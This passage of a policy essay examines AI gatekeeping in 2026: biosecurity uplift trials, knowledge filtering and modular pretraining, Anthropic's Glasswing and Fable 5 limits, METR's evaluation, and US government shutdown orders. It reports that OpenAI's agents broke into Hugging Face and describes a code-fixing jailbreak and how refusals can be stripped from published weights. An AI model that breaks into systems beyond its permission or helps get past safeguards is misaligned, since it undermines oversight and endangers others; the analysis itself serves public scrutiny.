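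The laboratory tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants worked without human guidance, and the AI models had their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference, and it probably did not triple the chances of success. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.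 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks, where the gain was 4.16-fold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use AI well could gain more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. These were closed models, so a gatekeeper's filters offered little protection in mid-2025.

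One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which text cannot teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The paper re-examines participants' notebooks and chat transcripts from a DNA assembly task. Of the 56 AI users whom the original study counted as having requested the right materials, only 12 (21%) succeeded, which suggests that most failed at the bench.

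But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and the models had often given bad advice. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%. The 29 may have been unusually careful, in which case others would have done worse even with good advice.

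Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience to prevent attacks. Neither of the February trials tested trained biologists, who would need less help and could do more with it.

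### Can safeguards survive publication?

If future models do help novices, open developers will need a way to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. The safeguards of closed models are not much use for this. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and has staff watch for suspicious accounts. When a developer publishes the weights, only the trained refusals go with them. The new owner doesn't have to run the filters, and no staff monitor how the model is used.

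Trained refusals are also fragile, because the training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge intact. Someone who removes the refusals can access that knowledge.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). For some models, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. A quick search for suspicious terms picked out the documents to remove. In a milder version, the search sent some documents to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models' unrelated abilities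 did not suffer.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. An attacker would have to collect specialist material to replace what the filter had removed, which could be expensive. The researchers note that just making their harmless substitute questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

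Despite filtering, the models could still use dangerous information supplied from outside, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. And O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on models much smaller than today's leading ones.

Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need. A vaccine researcher wants a model with knowledge of viruses, but training a separate frontier model for each kind of user would be far too expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce several versions of a model from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic.

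They added small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Text about viruses always changes the virology module, but changes the shared core only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. In simplified form, each modified layer of the finished model calculates

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of the model. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the full model for approved researchers.

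In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data. The modular approach took a fifth of the computing power needed to train five separately filtered models. It also worked better with imperfect labels. When half the training text had no subject label, the modular model with a subject removed predicted text on that subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. For a model trained on filtered data, the equivalent point was 85%. A lower figure means less knowledge remains, but 60% still leaves a good deal in place.

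The largest model in these tests had 5 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. Removal became more effective as the models grew, but nobody knows whether that continues in frontier models. Roland and colleagues also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps with a useful one. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for virology, because a general assistant can do without detailed knowledge of viruses, but a good programming assistant has to spot flaws in code. The modular research, which Anthropic called promising in its July statement on open weights, may give open developers a way to pass the safety tests that Amodei wants.

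### How much a head start is worth

Even when nobody can separate a dangerous ability from useful ones, a gatekeeper can still delay its spread. Mishcon de Reya accepts that closed weights "may buy time" but doubts that they change the long-term outcome. How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders can use it.

Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining exposure every h months. After t months, the share still exposed is 2^(−t/h), so the share they have fixed is

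1 − 2^(−t/h)

A head start of four months, roughly the average lag between closed and open models, lets defenders fix 75% if h is 2 months and 11% if h is 24 months. The last column of the table shows how long defenders would need to fix 90%, which is about 3.3 times h.

| Time to fix half of what remains | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 6 months | Fixed after 12 months | Time to fix 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
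| 2 months | 75% | 88% | 98% | 7 months |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 75% | 20 months |
| 24 months | 11% | 16% | 29% | 80 months |

These values of h are only illustrations, but software may belong near the top of the table. A company that has written a fix can test it automatically and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Many owners are slow to install fixes, though. Microsoft published one in March 2017 for the flaw that WannaCry used that May, yet the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Hospitals often can't switch off a scanner to update it, or need its manufacturer's approval first.

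Vaccines belong near the bottom. Someone has to manufacture every dose, keep it cold, deliver it and inject it. Before that, developers have to test the vaccine on people, which they cannot hurry because volunteers need weeks to build immunity and it takes months for enough of the unvaccinated ones to fall ill to allow a comparison. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. It then took most of 2021 to give half the world's people a first dose of any Covid vaccine. AI could speed up the design of the next vaccine, but the later steps took most of the time.

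The formula is too generous to biology, because it assumes that protection begins to spread at once. If the first dose arrives only after d months, defenders have fixed nothing until then, and afterwards they have fixed

1 − 2^(−(t − d)/h)

If a vaccine takes eleven months, as it did for Covid, a six-month head start for defenders is too short to protect anyone through vaccination. To develop a vaccine in advance, they would also need to know which virus an attacker was going to use. The head start might still leave time for measures that work against many diseases, such as improving air filters or stockpiling masks.

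A high percentage of fixed software flaws can also be misleading. If 75% of hospitals have fixed all their flaws, those hospitals are safe, but if every hospital has fixed only 75% of its flaws, an attacker may still be able to get into all of them. The delay before wider access also helps defenders only once they can use the restricted model, so a hospital that is not on the approved list gets no direct benefit from it.

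Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more may differ by field. In software, delaying release by about half a year could prevent a good deal of harm if most defenders have access and install the fixes, and wider release afterwards could help defenders more than attackers. In biology, where the same delay is too short for vaccines, the balance depends more on how much AI adds to what people can already do.

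## Companies as gatekeepers

Someone has to decide which defenders get a restricted model first, and in 2026 companies mostly made these decisions themselves. Their record can be judged by who made each decision, what evidence they used, who could appeal and who benefited.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that less careful developers might soon have models that could do the same. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to find its flaws first.

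Anthropic made the decision itself, though it was also talking to US officials. The evidence at first came from its own tests, but Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI later confirmed that Mythos was much better at carrying out attacks than earlier models. Willison (2026), who soon criticised Anthropic over Fable 5, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that Mythos had found and the software's maintainers had since fixed:

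- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

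By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave no total for those fixed, but said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some from those industries. It favoured organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce places, because a hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even without access to Mythos itself. But the hospital gets no help with software written for it alone. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers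 would probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 organisations had Mythos, at most 0.1% of that number.

In its April and June announcements, Anthropic did not mention any way for a rejected organisation to appeal. It suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. In October it was still running the programme itself, though it had opened a larger scheme in which security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

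Everyone who uses the repaired software gained from Glasswing. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also got a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic gained publicity and potential customers, since partners would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. But Anthropic also gave access to Google and Microsoft, its competitors in AI, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to keep an advantage over its rivals.

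### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but runs with extra filters. When a filter detects a request about hacking or sensitive biology, the service passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The public therefore did not get Mythos's hacking ability, even for defence.

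Anthropic handled requests about building frontier AI models differently. Willison reproduced a passage from the 319-page system card (the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards) in which Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests and that the limits would "not be visible to the user". The limits covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's request, steering the model's internal activity, or slightly adjusting its weights.

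Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This concentration suggests that the effect on a few users could be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected traffic and each made an average number of requests, 30% of their requests would get weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they each made ten times the average number, the share would be 3%.

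A user notices a refusal immediately, but a hidden drop in quality is much harder to detect. Suppose Fable 5 normally succeeds at 70% of some programming tasks and a hidden limit lowers this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 90 attempts with the limit and 90 without it, but only Anthropic could run the model without the limit.

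Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared the policy would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, some of which depends on advances in AI.

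Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and made them visible, but kept them in place. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, which let Anthropic release the model sooner. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company told Wired. The new version sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and informs the user.

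Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the system card, which is how critics learned of it, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the company had not documented it. A customer who hadn't read the card would not have known about the restriction, and even one who had could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

Anthropic kept the limits because it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says other developers might use the model to build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's, without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the filters enforced that ban against those most willing to break it. Anthropic said it was still uncertain how serious the danger was.

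Jeremy Howard, who opposed restricting models on the grounds that it would concentrate power, pointed out that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier AI research while denying that use to others. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow. Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic to Anthropic, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company had every right to deny its model to competitors, even if its motives were partly commercial, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

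Howard's criticism still applies to the visible limits. If Anthropic was concerned about developers with poor safeguards, it could have offered access to those that proved they had good ones, much as it did for security teams. Instead, the filters apply equally to careful and reckless rivals. The evidence of danger was also modest in June, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers at AI research. Five months later, an outside assessment suggested that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. That supports its reason for caution but also makes the advantage it kept look more valuable.

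### What an evaluator can see

That assessment came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic had invited in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them publish their conclusions. The update says evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially.

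According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. One of its estimates, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models alone but 1.4 times with other developers' models included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

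METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it to judge whether AI research has accelerated dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

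Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

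The redactions were unusually heavy. METR had studied four companies earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year. But METR works at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could decline to renew.

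On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report so that the committee could see the missing evidence. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

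A confidential copy would largely answer Anthropic's stated objection, because rivals would see it only if somebody leaked it. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but METR's staff have already read the material, and a parliament has a better claim to it than most other readers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals, which ABC News sets out in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

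OpenAI said an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly describe what they had shared.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

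Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. To judge whether dismissal was fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said and whether OpenAI had enforced them in similar cases, but OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's own oversight groups, the Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

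Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, that fear could weaken outside checks. An employee who is unsure what they may tell METR has a good reason to tell it as little as possible. Clear written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

### Commercial interest and regulatory capture

Advocates of open models see a pattern in these cases, in which a company describes its product as dangerous, restricts it in the name of safety, and then asks governments for rules that its smaller rivals will struggle to meet. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public.

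Rules can have this effect even when their supporters are sincere. If a compulsory safety test costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the test, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Amodei's testing proposal would exempt less capable models, which would remove much of this burden from startups and universities. The burden would still fall on small companies trying to reach the frontier and on developers of the most capable open models.

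AI companies can also gain influence through people who hold posts in both industry and government. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest". She did not claim that Anthropic had gained anything improper from it, but she asked what would prevent that, including how the government would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA holds.

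Some critics distrust both camps. Mowshowitz attacked Anthropic's hidden limits, but he also pointed out how much Nvidia, Microsoft and other signatories of the July letter would profit from free models. Onwurah's letter was as much about OpenAI as Anthropic. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether developers tested their models rigorously enough before release. Such critics want outsiders to scrutinise self-interested gatekeepers, and think publishing the weights would merely benefit a different set of companies.

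The charge of commercial interest fits the Fable 5 limits well, because they applied to Anthropic's competitors however careful those companies were. It fits Glasswing less well, because competitors were among the first to get Mythos. The redactions could be explained by profit or safety, since information that would help a rival build a better model threatens Anthropic's profits and, if Anthropic is right about the danger of a race, the public too. Anthropic could cite safety while acting to protect its profits, and outsiders couldn't tell.

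### When an interested party is right

A simple calculation shows how much a commercial motive weakens a company's warning. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is too dangerous to release. The table shows how three kinds of news should change that estimate. The probabilities are invented, and the last column is calculated using Bayes' rule.

| News | Chance of it if the model is dangerous | Chance of it if not | Belief afterwards |
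|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that helps the developer's business | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A delay that costs the developer money | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| An independent test that finds danger | 90% | 10% | 69% |

A warning that is profitable for the company is only weak evidence that its model is dangerous, because the company might well have issued it anyway. A delay that costs the company money is stronger evidence, even though a company with a dangerous model will often fail to delay. Independent tests are the strongest evidence, so it matters a great deal that Anthropic removed METR's best evidence from public view.

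Anthropic gave up sales of its best model by restricting Mythos Preview. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced larger sacrifices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Six weeks is about a third of the average four-month lag between open and closed models, so the delay would remove a substantial part of Anthropic's lead over other developers if they kept up their pace.

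The training delay may improve safety only slightly. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals have no obligation to wait.

The release pause protects people from misuse of a new model, but it could also widen the gap that Howard complained about in June. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. After that, its own researchers could use a model that the public could not buy, perhaps for months. A longer wait before internal use would answer Howard's objection better, but it would delay Anthropic's research more.

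Anthropic made both decisions itself and can reverse them without anyone's permission. A British MP asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed the pause with the United States. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that it was closely monitoring frontier models and spoke regularly with Washington about AI, but it did not mention the pause. In his essay, Amodei also asks for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, that would take some of these decisions away from Anthropic and its competitors.

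## Governments as gatekeepers, and the idea of a single national project

A government that decides who may use a model has no competing product to sell, and it faces much stronger checks than a company restricting its own model, because it answers to voters, a legislature and the courts. In 2026 the US government acted as gatekeeper in two disputes with Anthropic, one over a military contract and the other over Fable 5, and both times it relied on laws written for other purposes.

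### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials on Thursday night that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

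According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department export control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a second model. The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its other models running.

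Anthropic said the letter did not explain the danger. The next day, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

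Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

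Many security professionals signed an open letter that accused the government of taking the best models away from defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group behind it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports. They did not all oppose government control. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies but asks for a more transparent process.

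### The best case for the government

Officials had to decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, about a model that anyone could use. Suppose that switching it off for a few days costs society C, including the harm to defenders who lose access, and that the feared misuse would cost H. If p is the chance that the shutdown prevents that misuse, it is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If the misuse would do 50 times as much harm as the shutdown, a 2% chance of misuse is enough to justify shutting down. The government could also restore access later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid.

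Amazon was also a credible source for the warning, since it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and so stood to lose money from the shutdown. Théodore Christakis, a law professor who criticised the order's process, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on such a warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, accepts that the White House needs the power to take a model offline for good reason, and thinks Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked. But he concludes that the alleged jailbreak was only a request to fix some code.

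This case supports a short pause better than an 18-day shutdown. The harm from a shutdown grows every day, while testing should quickly show whether the danger is real. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced the risk, because an attacker could get the same help from other models.

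### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Many of Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos.

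Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what the company had done in the meantime. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release;
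- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and new safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how hard it is to find. The scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic could not agree whether a request to fix code was a serious threat.

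Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official defence of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

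### Using export law to switch off a model

US export law mainly governs goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. It also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic directive, by contrast, covered foreigners everywhere.

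Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not identify which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a chatbot is an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can use those answers for distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs in machine-readable form, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

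Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis at least plausible, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But he also pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce ended the order a week later.

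The law also led the government to exclude the wrong people. The order barred a French hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but did not apply to an American criminal. Christakis thinks the government wanted the model taken offline for everyone and chose export controls because no law clearly allowed it to recall an AI product at home. European politicians still took the shutdown as proof that they could not rely on American models. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to alternatives and foreign countries to develop them.

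The order had several of the faults that critics found in Anthropic's decisions. A few officials decided in private, on evidence they did not publish, and customers had no obvious way to appeal. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had judged all models by the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. Elected politicians could at least question Kessler in public, which is harder to do with a company's safety team.

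Kessler told them that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments. He expected more rules on frontier models, and for now pointed to an executive order from early June that lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Asked what would happen if a developer declined, he said companies knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Backed by that threat, the voluntary scheme is close to compulsory licensing, but it lacks the published standards and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

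### The Pentagon's designation

The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic was over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

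In letters dated 3 March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two separate laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

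| Law | Court | First ruling | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, San Francisco | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | August: designation unlawful |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court, Washington DC | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the San Francisco judge called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". One reason was that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic straight after the designation, which was inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. The court found "ample support"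 for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The rulings concern different laws, so the second did not overturn the first, but it left the Pentagon with a valid basis for its restrictions. After the September ruling Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, also objected, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

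The Pentagon's best argument is that voters choose the government that runs the army, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations the army may carry out. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't object in the middle of a war. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else. The designation also limited which software other companies could use for defence work, and it gave every AI developer a reason to hesitate before refusing the government. That matters because developers who can refuse are one of the few obstacles to a leader who wants to use AI for a coup.

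Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with this dispute. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, added to suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. There is no direct evidence of a link, but a transparent process with published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether there was one.

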